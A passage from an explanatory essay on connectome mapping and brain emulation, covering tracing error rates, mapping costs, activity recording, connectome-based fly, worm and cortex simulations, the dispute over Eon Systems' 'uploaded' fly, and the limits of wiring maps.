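where L is the total length of the axon's branches and λ is the average distance between errors. Suppose L is 10 centimetres. With one error per centimetre, only about 1 axon in 22,000 comes out right. With one error every 10 centimetres, 37% do. A tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore makes a huge difference, but most axons still need attention.

Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, improved accuracy by about this much. It first identifies short segments of neurons, then tries different ways of joining them and checks whether the resulting shapes look like real neurons. For a whole mouse brain, it could make proofreading up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed.

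Google has since improved PATHFINDER by training it partly on AI-generated neuron shapes. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, describe a model that learned from 1,795 mouse axons to generate new shapes, which human experts could not tell from real ones. Adding these shapes to the training data reduced errors by 4.4%, which would save an estimated 157 person-years of work on a whole mouse brain.

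Programs can also learn from past corrections how to make new ones. Huang and colleagues used the male fly data to develop a system that could get about 90% of the benefit of one type of proofreading with about 20% of the effort. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps so that others can train and compare such systems.

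E11 Bio's solution is to label the neurons before tracing them. Each neuron receives genetic instructions to make a random combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode. Antibodies then reveal the proteins under a light microscope. If fragments on either side of a gap carry the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron. Twenty proteins, each present or absent, would give about a million combinations, so neighbouring neurons would rarely match by chance.

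Barcodes add information that shape alone can't provide, so they are especially useful where a thin axon disappears for a short distance. E11 Bio calls this "self-proofreading" and estimates that it could address 95% of current costs. The technique is still a proof of concept, and it would have to reach nearly every neuron in the brain and label thin branches as clearly as thick ones.

### What researchers have mapped

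| Animal | Mapped region | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | Whole nervous system, about 300 neurons | Complete, with about ten datasets from different animals |
| Fruit fly, female | Brain, 139,255 neurons | Complete since 2024; a newer map includes the nerve cord |
| Fruit fly, male | Brain and nerve cord, 166,691 neurons | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain | Imaged several times; proofreading continues |
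| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About 0.2% of the brain; proofreaders have corrected a small fraction of the neurons |
| Human | About 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, about 16,000 neurons | About 0.00007% of the brain; 104 neurons fully proofread |

The first map of a worm's wiring, published in 1986, took about 15 years. The biologists tried using a computer, but it had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so they traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. The map combined data from five worms, including a larva and a male. Newer maps of individual worms show that even genetically identical animals differ in some synapses.

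FlyWire, the female fly map, began with 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). It covers just the brain, so it shows the neurons that carry commands to the body only as far as the neck. Biologists had separate maps of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, but these came from other flies. To follow a signal from the eye to a leg, they had to match neuron types between animals.

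The male map has no such break because its brain and nerve cord come from the same fly, with the neck intact. Berg and colleagues used it to calculate how much information could flow from each sense to each group of muscles. Neurons that pass through the neck tended to specialise in one sense or one group of muscles, but rarely both. The calculation ignored whether connections were excitatory or inhibitory, so it shows possible routes for information, not what the fly does. Several groups have also used fly maps to build working models and game demonstrations.

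Comparing maps of several flies shows how well one fly's map can represent another's brain. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to a type in earlier maps, so a single map is useful for studying flies in general. But a person's memories presumably depend on details that differ between individuals, so a map of someone else's brain would not capture them.

Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced the male map's publication in *Cell* in September 2026. They called it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons and said a fully proofread zebrafish map was still to come. The only mouse work they mentioned covered part of the brain. No group had announced a whole mouse connectome by early October 2026.

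The human sample, mapped by Google and Harvard University, shows why small samples are still useful. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes rare cases in which, for unknown reasons, one axon makes repeated synapses with the same target neuron. The Transmitter reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the FlyWire images, now plans to help other researchers map many smaller samples instead of attempting another enormous brain.

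### The price of a mouse brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Extending that trend, they project a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030.

Comparing species by cost per neuron is also misleading. The male fly map covers about 500 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron, while a mouse brain has about 7,000 and a human brain about 14,000. A mouse neuron therefore requires about 14 times as much imaging as a fly neuron, and its longer axon gives the software more chances to make a mistake.

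The most detailed estimate for mapping a mouse brain came from the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, in 2023. According to Asimov Press, it put imaging at $200–300 million, using 20 electron microscopes for about five years, and proofreading at another $7–21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years. The estimate assumed much faster microscopy. At the speed of the male fly project, imaging a mouse brain would take about 46,000 microscope-years, not the 100 that Wellcome allowed.

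The Asimov Press essay argues that expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER now make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. By the Wellcome figures, proofreading would cost $83–250 million if it were made 84 times cheaper, and imaging would cost $20–30 million if E11 Bio is right that light microscopy costs a tenth as much. The total would be roughly $100–280 million, so the essay's claim is plausible only if nearly everything goes well.

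If a 4.4% reduction in errors saves 157 person-years of proofreading, the total must be about 3,600 person-years, assuming that proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors. The essay's figure of 67,200 cubic micrometres proofread per hour gives about 3,700. At $50,000 per person per year, proofreading alone would cost about $180 million. To stay within $100 million, the project would need barcodes or better software to eliminate much of this work.

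Nobody has shown that these savings can be combined. Google measured PATHFINDER's accuracy on electron microscope images of mouse cortex, but the cheaper plan uses light microscopy. Barcodes might help with the same errors that PATHFINDER already fixes, in which case the savings would overlap. Most tests have also used small pieces of cortex, whereas mapping a whole brain requires following axons through white matter to distant regions.

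Zanichelli and colleagues give a more cautious budget of $1 billion for mapping a mouse brain, or about $14 per neuron. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain, and their results should make the estimates more reliable.

### From a mouse to a human

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and, at roughly 1,200 cubic centimetres, about 2,400 times the volume. The amount of data follows from the volume. If each voxel is 10 nanometres wide and takes up 2 bytes, then

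`(1.2 × 10²⁴ nm³ ÷ 10³ nm³ per voxel) × 2 bytes = 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes`

or 2.4 zettabytes, which is 2.4 billion drives of one terabyte each. A mouse brain would need about 1 exabyte, a thousandth of a zettabyte. (Wellcome's figure for the mouse was about half that.) Some compression methods reduce the amount by up to 128 times, which would bring the human total down to about 19 exabytes. That is still expensive, but storage is probably not the hardest part.

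At current speeds, imaging a human brain within ten years would require about 30,000 electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the necessary facilities to modern semiconductor plants. Correcting the map with today's PATHFINDER would take nearly 9 million person-years, so proofreading would have to become almost fully automatic.

The survey budgets $100 billion for mapping a human brain, or a little over $1 per neuron. Recent zebrafish work cost $100 per neuron, and at that rate a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. To meet the survey's budget, the cost per neuron would have to fall about a hundredfold, even though human neurons are much larger than those of zebrafish.

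Some of the methods that make mapping a mouse brain affordable may not work for people. Neurons have to be alive to make protein barcodes, so a laboratory couldn't add them to a donated brain after death. Adding them during life would mean putting foreign genes into nearly every neuron, which would be a serious medical intervention in itself. No one has tried expansion microscopy on anything close to a whole human brain, which would swell to nearly 10 cubic metres if it expanded 20-fold in each dimension.

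### Recording a living brain

Recordings of a brain's activity show which of the possible routes on its wiring map signals actually take. To build an emulation, modellers use some recordings to set properties that the wiring doesn't reveal, then use others to test whether the finished model behaves like the original.

Calcium imaging records the most neurons at once. Biologists genetically modify an animal's neurons to make a protein that glows when it binds calcium. Calcium flows into a neuron when the neuron fires, and a microscope films the glow. Researchers have used this method to record up to about a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex, roughly 1% of the neurons in the mouse's brain.

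The main weakness is speed. With one widely used protein, the glow takes about 150 milliseconds to fade by half. If a neuron fires 20 times a second, nearly 80% of the glow from one spike remains when the next arrives, so the spikes blur together. Newer proteins fade in about 40 milliseconds, but microscopes that scan a volume of tissue typically capture only 1 to 5 images a second, and the million-neuron recordings captured about one.

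Voltage imaging uses indicators that respond directly to the voltage across a neuron's membrane, so it can capture individual spikes and the smaller changes between them. But the indicators work only in the membrane, a tiny part of the cell, and the signal is faint. Detecting it requires brighter light, which damages the tissue and usually limits recordings to minutes. Researchers have recently used the method to record tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish.

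Probes are thin shafts covered with electrodes that detect the spikes of nearby neurons. They time spikes to within a millisecond and work at any depth. But they record only hundreds to a few thousand neurons, and inserting enough of them to cover a brain would destroy much of it.

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best coverage is about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, which are small and transparent. In the worm it is about half of all neurons. Atanas and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, filmed about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 freely moving worms, in 16-minute sessions at 1.7 images a second. Even in the easiest animals to record, the recordings cover a tiny part of the animal's life and only some of the behavior it is capable of.

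Tissue scatters light, which limits how much of a larger brain microscopes can record. Even the deepest-reaching standard microscopes can image only 1 to 1.3 millimetres into a mouse's brain. Functional MRI can cover a person's whole brain, but each cubic millimetre of the scan combines the activity of tens of thousands of neurons. The signal is also so slow that more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image.

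Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a human brain will remain permanently out of reach. That is a strong claim for a technology forecast, but no current method is close to overcoming these limits. Mapping, by contrast, could take decades if necessary, because fixed tissue doesn't change while technicians work on it. The survey therefore recommends learning how wiring relates to activity in small animals, then using that knowledge to infer the activity that nobody can record in larger ones. Nobody knows whether rules learned from a fish would work in a human cortex.

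### Maps and recordings from the same animal

To learn how a brain's wiring relates to its activity, researchers ideally need a wiring map and an activity recording from the same animal. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a mismatch between a model's predictions and the recorded activity comes from a bad model or from differences between the two animals.

Few brains have both a wiring map and an activity recording because both procedures have to succeed in the same animal. Researchers must first modify the animal's neurons, keep it still enough to film, and record a useful range of behaviour. They then have to kill it, preserve the brain well enough for mapping, and match each neuron in the film to one in the microscope images, even though fixing and cutting the tissue changes its shape. They can't repeat the recording if the preservation fails, and they may spend years on the map before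 discovering the limitations of a poor recording.

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is one of the exceptions, since researchers filmed activity in many of its neurons before mapping them. But many of these neurons' connections are with cells outside that piece of cortex, so much of their input is missing from the map.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using a zebrafish larva, whose whole brain is small enough to film and map. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset called Fish Fire&Wire, which combines recordings of activity across the brain with a wiring map from the same fish. Once the dataset is proofread, modellers will be able to test how well the wiring of an entire vertebrate brain predicts its activity.

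## Simulations built from brain maps

A wiring map lists neurons and counts the synapses between them. To turn the map into a simulation, a modeller has to add rules for how each neuron responds to input and how strongly each synapse acts. Nobody has measured most of these properties, so every simulation of a mapped brain rests partly on assumptions. A simulation is much more useful if someone can check its assumptions against a living animal.

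### A fly brain with one adjustable number

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) uses about the simplest assumptions possible. Its model has 127,400 neurons from an early version of the female fly map. All are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with the same resting voltage, threshold and leak, and they differ only in their connections. Wang and colleagues later ran the model on Loihi 2.

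The effect of one neuron's spike on another is

`w = s × n × W_syn`

where n is the number of synapses between them, taken from the map. The sign s is +1 if the sending neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. It depends on the sending neuron's predicted transmitter. Shiu and colleagues counted neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory, even the 7% or so that release neuromodulators such as dopamine. W_syn is the strength of a single synapse, and every synapse in the model has the same value, 0.275 millivolts.

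That value is the only number the group tuned by hand. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a feeding motor neuron fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

### From sugar to the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. Shiu and colleagues fed random spikes into the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the model, at average rates from 10 to 200 a second. The activity spread through the feeding region at the base of the brain and reached MN9. Only 45 neurons responded to the weakest stimulus and 455 to the strongest. MN9 fired more on the side opposite the sugar, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food.

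MN9's response to sugar is weak evidence by itself, because the group had set W_syn to produce it. The comparison with shuffled wiring is more convincing. Strong sugar stimulation activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 when the group shuffled the connection weights at random. Tuning W_syn on the real wiring gave that wiring some advantage, but changing W_syn by 30% in either direction still left the model's overall accuracy at 85% to 88%.

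In the model, the group then activated each of the 200 most responsive neurons in turn, and in separate runs silenced each one while stimulating the sugar sensors. Activating any one of 47 neurons was enough to make MN9 fire, and 14 of these were also necessary for a normal response to sugar.

To test such predictions, the group bred flies in which red light activated one type of neuron at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. They tried 106 types. The model predicted that 11 would lift it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but it missed 4 of the 14 that trigger the movement. Predicting "no" for every type would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%.

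Across all the experiments, 91% of 164 predictions agreed with the results. Without the screen of 106 types, in which "no" was usually the right answer, the figure was 84%. A later announcement, *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* by Eon Systems co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, gives the model's accuracy as 95%, which matches the figure for the screen alone. All of these figures are for predictions about taste and grooming circuits, mostly about whether a particular neuron responds or whether activating it moves a body part. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's actual firing rates are probably wrong.

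Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e helped attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on sugar, except when the sugar was very concentrated, and experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. The two synapse counts alone could not have shown this difference, because in the model the second group also activates inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

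Most of the model's failures come from its assumptions. It assumes that every neuron is silent until something excites it. Inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing, so the model failed to predict that Phantom, an inhibitory cell type, triggers feeding. The results also depend on which neurotransmitters the model treats as excitatory. Glutamate can excite some fly neurons, but when the group treated it as excitatory throughout the brain, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the simulation.

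The model matches the brain reasonably well in structure and, for the circuits tested, in the broad pattern of activity. It can't learn and has no body. It has 91% of the neurons in the finished female map, which just meets the size requirement for a minimal brain emulation in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. The same definition also requires a diversity of cell types, which the model's identical neurons hardly represent.

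Another approach is to keep the mapped wiring and train the unknown parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues did this with a model of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, which they trained to detect motion. The activity of the model's neurons then matched recordings from real flies in dozens of experiments. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the Princeton neuroscientist Sebastian Seung calls work like this the start of a new field of brain simulation based on connectomes. That seems fair for well-studied fly circuits, where biologists can check a model's neurons against the same neurons in the animal.

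### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself, and ate. A display of flickering neurons ran beside it. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). Two days later the company published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which lets readers distinguish the parts of the system.

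| Part | Where it came from | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Central brain | The 2024 model, built from the female fly map | Turned taste and touch signals into activity in a few output neurons |
| Vision | The trained visual model, also based on mapped wiring | Fed activity into the brain model, with little effect on behaviour |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, an existing simulator with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly | Moved through a virtual world and detected contact |
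| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies | Coordinated the legs |
| Links from brain to body | Chosen by hand | Set how far each output neuron changed speed, direction or behaviour |

The parts work in a loop. When the virtual fly touches sugar, software activates the sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads a few output neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, set the steering, and another, oDN1, sets the forward speed. Other descending neurons trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding. The body's controllers turn these commands into movement for the next 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats.

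The brain model therefore doesn't compute the leg movements needed to take a step. Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which connect to a nerve cord of about 15,000 neurons that helps coordinate the legs. The female map stops at the neck, so the model has no nerve cord.

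Eon acknowledges most of this. It calls the visual activity "somewhat decorative" and says the links between brain and body can be fairly arbitrary. The virtual fly lacks hunger, hormones and learning, and Eon warns against taking it as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour. Andregg noted that nobody had scanned the body of the mapped fly and that the virtual fly can't form long-term memories.

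He nevertheless claimed "91% behavior accuracy", without explaining the figure. It matches the overall score in the 2024 paper. If that is its source, it applies to a brain model without a body and does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

### The dispute over the word "uploaded"

Critics mainly objected that the brain model did less than was claimed. Preserving Hope argues that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced with a short script: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward.

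The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body with its own trained movements can hide a bad brain model, because the body's controllers can turn even noisy commands into a convincing step. A proper test would compare activity in the model with activity in a living fly, including when the fly is not performing a task. For example, a fly has a ring of neurons whose activity tracks which way it is facing, and a good emulation should reproduce that activity. To be called an upload, it should also contain the memories or synaptic strengths of a particular fly.

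Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, was a private adviser to Eon. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Although he supports the eventual aim of uploading people, he called the video misleading in a statement on X. He argued that neuroscientists still need to measure the electrical and molecular behaviour of each type of neuron and synapse, and that uploading a fly is probably years to decades away. One of Eon's founders replied that Hayworth was judging a short social media post as if it were a scientific paper.

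Researchers who study fly brains and neural networks were also unconvinced. In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), an article in The Verge, the Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates says that such a large claim needed a full description of the method and a comparison with real behaviour. He adds that the simulated fly does not fly. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University says that the model lacks neurotransmitters and connection strengths. This is only partly right, because the model approximates both with predicted signs and synapse counts, though these are not measured strengths.

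The most memorable criticism came from an experiment in *The digital sphinx*, in which Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body in a simulation. They sent signals from the fly's legs to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the legs. The result walked like a fly even though worms have no legs, so realistic walking is poor evidence that a model's brain is right. The paper's reviewers called it an important response to the sensational claims, but criticised its thin coverage of earlier worm models.

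The comparison with Eon's fly is not exact. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error training method, to join the fly's parts. Eon instead describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. In both accounts, the walking skill came from outside the connectome. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that a random network connected to the same body might also produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to rule this out.

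Shiu largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the fly was not a complete copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg defended the word "uploaded", telling The Verge that there are different levels of uploading and that his team thinks the fly is conscious in a limited sense. He gave no test that could confirm that the fly is conscious. Preserving Hope replies that if partial uploads count, the 2024 brain model was already an upload, and so is almost any model based on real anatomy.

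The critics are right about the walking, but the wiring probably contributed to feeding, because shuffling it in the model without a body eliminated the response to sugar. The obvious control would be to rerun Eon's fly with the same body and links but shuffled wiring. So far, Eon has shown that a simulated fly brain can choose between a few ready-made behaviours in a closed loop, which is useful but far short of an upload.

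### The fly that played Doom

Programmers began connecting the finished male fly map to video games almost immediately after Google and Janelia announced it in September 2026. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Oklahoma, built the best-documented example, which plays the shooting game *Doom*. Each frame of the game sends signals to 3,335 model photoreceptors for brightness and 811 for colour. Activity then spreads through the simulated nervous system, and a program converts the output into turning, moving and shooting.

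Wormuth also tried to make the simulated fly learn. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, damage to the player triggers two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that stores learned associations. This is more faithful to the biology than training a separate program to play, but Wormuth warns that there is no evidence of learning, and an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reports that the character still couldn't survive after thousands of rounds. Wormuth says in Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) that the fly has killed an enemy, but he doesn't think it has learned that it needs to.

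We learn even less about flies from most of the other demonstrations. Jessica Paquette used an AI coding tool to connect the connectome to *Super Mario 64* for fun, and in her video Mario keeps jumping into a wall. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that a simulated fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* was trained so heavily on one song that it can't play others and hardly uses what it sees. Other programmers train a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjust the connectome's own weights, until it plays the game well, but a random network in place of the connectome might do as well.

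Mineault, who likes the projects as public science, says getting an intact connectome to run the whole loop from sensation to movement remains a research problem. The male map should make this easier because it includes the nerve cord, which Eon's fly lacked. But nobody has yet published a virtual fly that uses its mapped nerve cord to walk and find food without trained controllers.

### Worms and fish

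The worm ought to be the easiest animal to simulate, because its nervous system is tiny and was mapped long ago. OpenWorm, an international volunteer project that began in 2011, has published a detailed virtual body and models of the worm's nervous system. The body can crawl and swim when a program sends waves of contraction along its muscles. But the project has not produced a simulated nervous system that generates the worm's normal range of behaviour.

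The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has come closer with BAAIWorm. *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024) describes a network of 136 worm neurons, with realistic shapes and ion channels, in a soft body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm moves towards food in a zigzag, much as a real one does. The wiring came from maps, but the modellers adjusted the connection strengths until the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together as it does in recordings, so the match with recorded activity is partly a result of fitting. They also trained the link from motor neurons to muscles. The virtual worm still lacks more than half of the real worm's neurons.

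For zebrafish, researchers have started from activity instead. Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) created ZAPBench, a benchmark based on about two hours of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in one larval fish as it responded to moving images. Given a stretch of this activity, a program must predict roughly the next half-minute. The score is the average error, so researchers can compare very different methods on the same data. The programs that do well are forecasting models that don't use the fish's wiring, so a good score does not show that a program has reproduced the causes of the activity. Once a wiring map of the same fish is ready, modellers can check whether it improves the forecasts.

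### Blue Brain and the mouse cortex

The best-known attempt to simulate a mammal's brain, the Blue Brain Project, began without a complete wiring map. Henry Markram started the project in Switzerland in 2005, and in 2009 he said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram and colleagues, 2015) describes the simulation the project had built by then, which had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses and represented a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex.

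The neurons were far more realistic than those in the fly model, with branching dendrites and many kinds of ion channel, but the wiring was an educated guess. The group measured a sample of neurons, filled a virtual block of tissue with copies, and used rules to decide which contacts between their branches should become synapses. The model reproduced several patterns seen in living tissue, including shifts between synchronised and irregular firing. However, no neuron in it corresponded to a particular neuron in a rat, so nobody could test its predictions cell by cell.

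Markram's ambition also shaped the Human Brain Project, which the European Union began funding in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow aims, and Markram lost his leading role the following year. By the time it ended in 2023, the project had produced brain atlases and computing tools for other researchers but had not simulated a human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

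In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese computer scientists built a much larger model of this kind on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. It represents the whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The simulated neurons have branches and ion channels, and each simulated second takes about 32 seconds to compute.

The group mainly measured this speed, which is a considerable engineering achievement. They built the wiring statistically, from data on cell types and on how strongly regions connect. The model has about 2,700 synapses per neuron, while the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex has more than 4,000. The model also leaves out plasticity and neuromodulators, and it receives nothing like a mouse's normal sensory input. The work shows that a computer could run a detailed model of a mouse cortex if someone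 supplied the right biological data.

### A human brain by number of neurons

The largest simulation comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu et al., 2024) describes a simulation of 86 billion simple spiking neurons, the usual estimate for the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. Each second of brain activity took about two minutes to simulate.

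Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain, so the group inferred the connections from MRI scans of a living person. One type of scan estimates where large bundles of axons run between areas. A typical scan with voxels 3 millimetres wide would divide the brain into about 44,000 pieces of some 2 million neurons each. It can't show which neuron in one piece connects to which neuron in another, so the program fills in those connections statistically. The network has 47.8 trillion synapses, less than half the lowest estimate for a human brain.

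The group then adjusted the model until its activity matched another type of scan, which measures changes in blood oxygen. The match was close when the person was resting, and the model also reproduced some of the brain's response to a visual task. But a good fit is much less impressive when the model was adjusted using the same data. Many different networks could also produce the same blurred signal, as with the language model trained on a diary. The simulation does not think, speak or remember anything the scanned person knew.

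### Why bigger has not meant better

| Simulation | Structure | Activity | Learning | Job in a body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (BAAIWorm) | Partly: 136 of 302 neurons | Partly, by fitting | No | Partly: finds food, with trained links to the muscles |
| Fly brain model (2024) | Largely, apart from cell types | Partly: predicts which neurons respond | No | No body |
| Eon's fly | The same brain model | Not tested in the body | No | Only with trained controllers |
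| Fly playing *Doom* | Male fly map, simplified neurons | Not shown | Tried without success | No: plays a game, badly |
| Zebrafish forecasts | No | Partly: short-term predictions | No | No |
| Rat cortex (Blue Brain) | Statistically | Partly: some general patterns | No | No |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Statistically | Not yet shown in detail | No | No |
| Human-scale run at Fudan | Only the large-scale links | Only blurred signals, by fitting | No | No |

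The simulations that best match real brains are small, and the human-sized one matches almost none of a person's wiring. The main reason is that computing power is easier to get than data. A program that can generate a million neurons from statistical rules can generate a billion with more processors and no new biological data. Adding a million measured neurons takes years of imaging and proofreading, and the resulting map still lacks the connection strengths and cell properties that modellers have to assume.

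Larger simulations are also harder to check. Biologists can find the MN9 neuron in one fly after another, activate it and observe the effect. Nobody can do that for billions of human neurons, so modellers compare large simulations with average signals that many wrong models could match. Adding detail to each neuron doesn't solve this. Blue Brain's neurons were much more realistic than the fly model's, but the fly model made testable predictions about particular cells.

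Supporters of large simulations can reasonably argue that the software has to be ready before the data are available. Engineers working on the Fugaku supercomputer have already solved some of the problems of storing billions of synapses and passing spikes between thousands of processors. The same methods could be used to simulate a mouse cortex from measurements, but neuroscientists would first need a map of the mouse's wiring and a way to estimate the properties the map doesn't show.

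## What a wiring map leaves out

Two model neurons are enough to show why the properties missing from a map matter. Suppose each neuron receives a constant drive of 1 and inhibits the other with strength w. Each one's firing rate then moves towards

`max(0, 1 − w × the other neuron's rate)`

where "max" keeps the rate from falling below zero. Whatever the value of w, a diagram of the wiring shows two neurons that inhibit each other.

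When w is 0.5, both neurons settle at a rate of 2/3, and they return to it after a small disturbance. When w is 2, they can balance at 1/3, but the balance is unstable. If one neuron gets slightly ahead, it inhibits the other more and receives less inhibition in return, so its lead grows until it fires at a rate of 1 and the other is silent. While both neurons are firing, the gap between their rates, D, follows

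`τ dD/dt = (w − 1) D`

where τ is the time constant of the neurons' response. The gap shrinks if w is below 1 and grows if w is above 1.

The two versions of the circuit compute different things. At w = 0.5 the response is graded, so raising one neuron's drive to 1.1 moves the rates to 0.8 and 0.6. At w = 2 the circuit is a switch with a memory, because the silent neuron would need a drive above 2 to start firing again.

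*Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) proves a more general result for networks without loops. If the neurons can have any response properties that a broad mathematical model allows, every such network, however deep, has a two-layer equivalent that performs exactly the same computation. So the depth of the wiring doesn't rule out any computation unless we know more about the neurons. Real neurons have a narrower range of properties, so real wiring should constrain function more than the proof suggests.

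### Strength, sign and delay

Modellers usually estimate the strength of a connection from the number or size of its synapses. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, report that for some classes of synapse, size and cell type together predict a substantial fraction of the variation in the receiving neuron's response. But synapses that look alike can behave differently, and some that look normal under an electron microscope are silent. Strength depends partly on the receptor molecules in the receiving membrane and how they line up with the sites that release transmitter. Molecular labels could reveal much of this, but even a count of the receptors would not give the strength directly, because cells also regulate how well their receptors work.

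A wiring map may also not show whether a connection excites or inhibits. Some neurons in the mammalian retina release both GABA, which usually inhibits, and acetylcholine, which often excites. In the worm *C. elegans*, a temperature-sensing neuron called AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY through glutamate, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases a peptide (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*).

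Delays are easier to estimate. A spike travelling at half a metre per second along a thin, uninsulated axon takes 200 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres, while one travelling at 10 metres per second along an insulated axon takes 10 milliseconds. A good map shows the axon's length, thickness and insulation, so modellers can roughly calculate the spike's travel time. The synapse's receptors then affect how quickly it acts and for how long. Mineault notes that the 2024 fly brain model avoids the problem by giving every connection the same delay.

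### Ion channels and dendrites

A neuron's ion channels determine how it turns input into spikes. Depending on the mixture of channels, a steady input can produce evenly spaced spikes, bursts, or a single spike followed by silence. An electron microscope shows the neuron's shape but not which channels it has or where they are.

Channels also affect how dendrites respond to input. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of dendritic computation, describes electrical pulses in dendrites that are largest when the input barely reaches threshold and smaller when the input is stronger. One branch can therefore respond strongly to either of two inputs alone and weakly to both together. A point neuron that applies an ordinary threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs can't do this. A detailed map shows which synapses share a branch, but without information about the channels, modellers can't tell whether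 the branch adds its inputs or does something more complicated.

*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) reports that an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate a rat pyramidal neuron. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) describes the same test on human neurons. Networks of equal size imitated human neurons less accurately than they imitated rat neurons, apparently because human dendrites are larger and more branched, and because their NMDA receptors, which amplify simultaneous inputs, respond more steeply.

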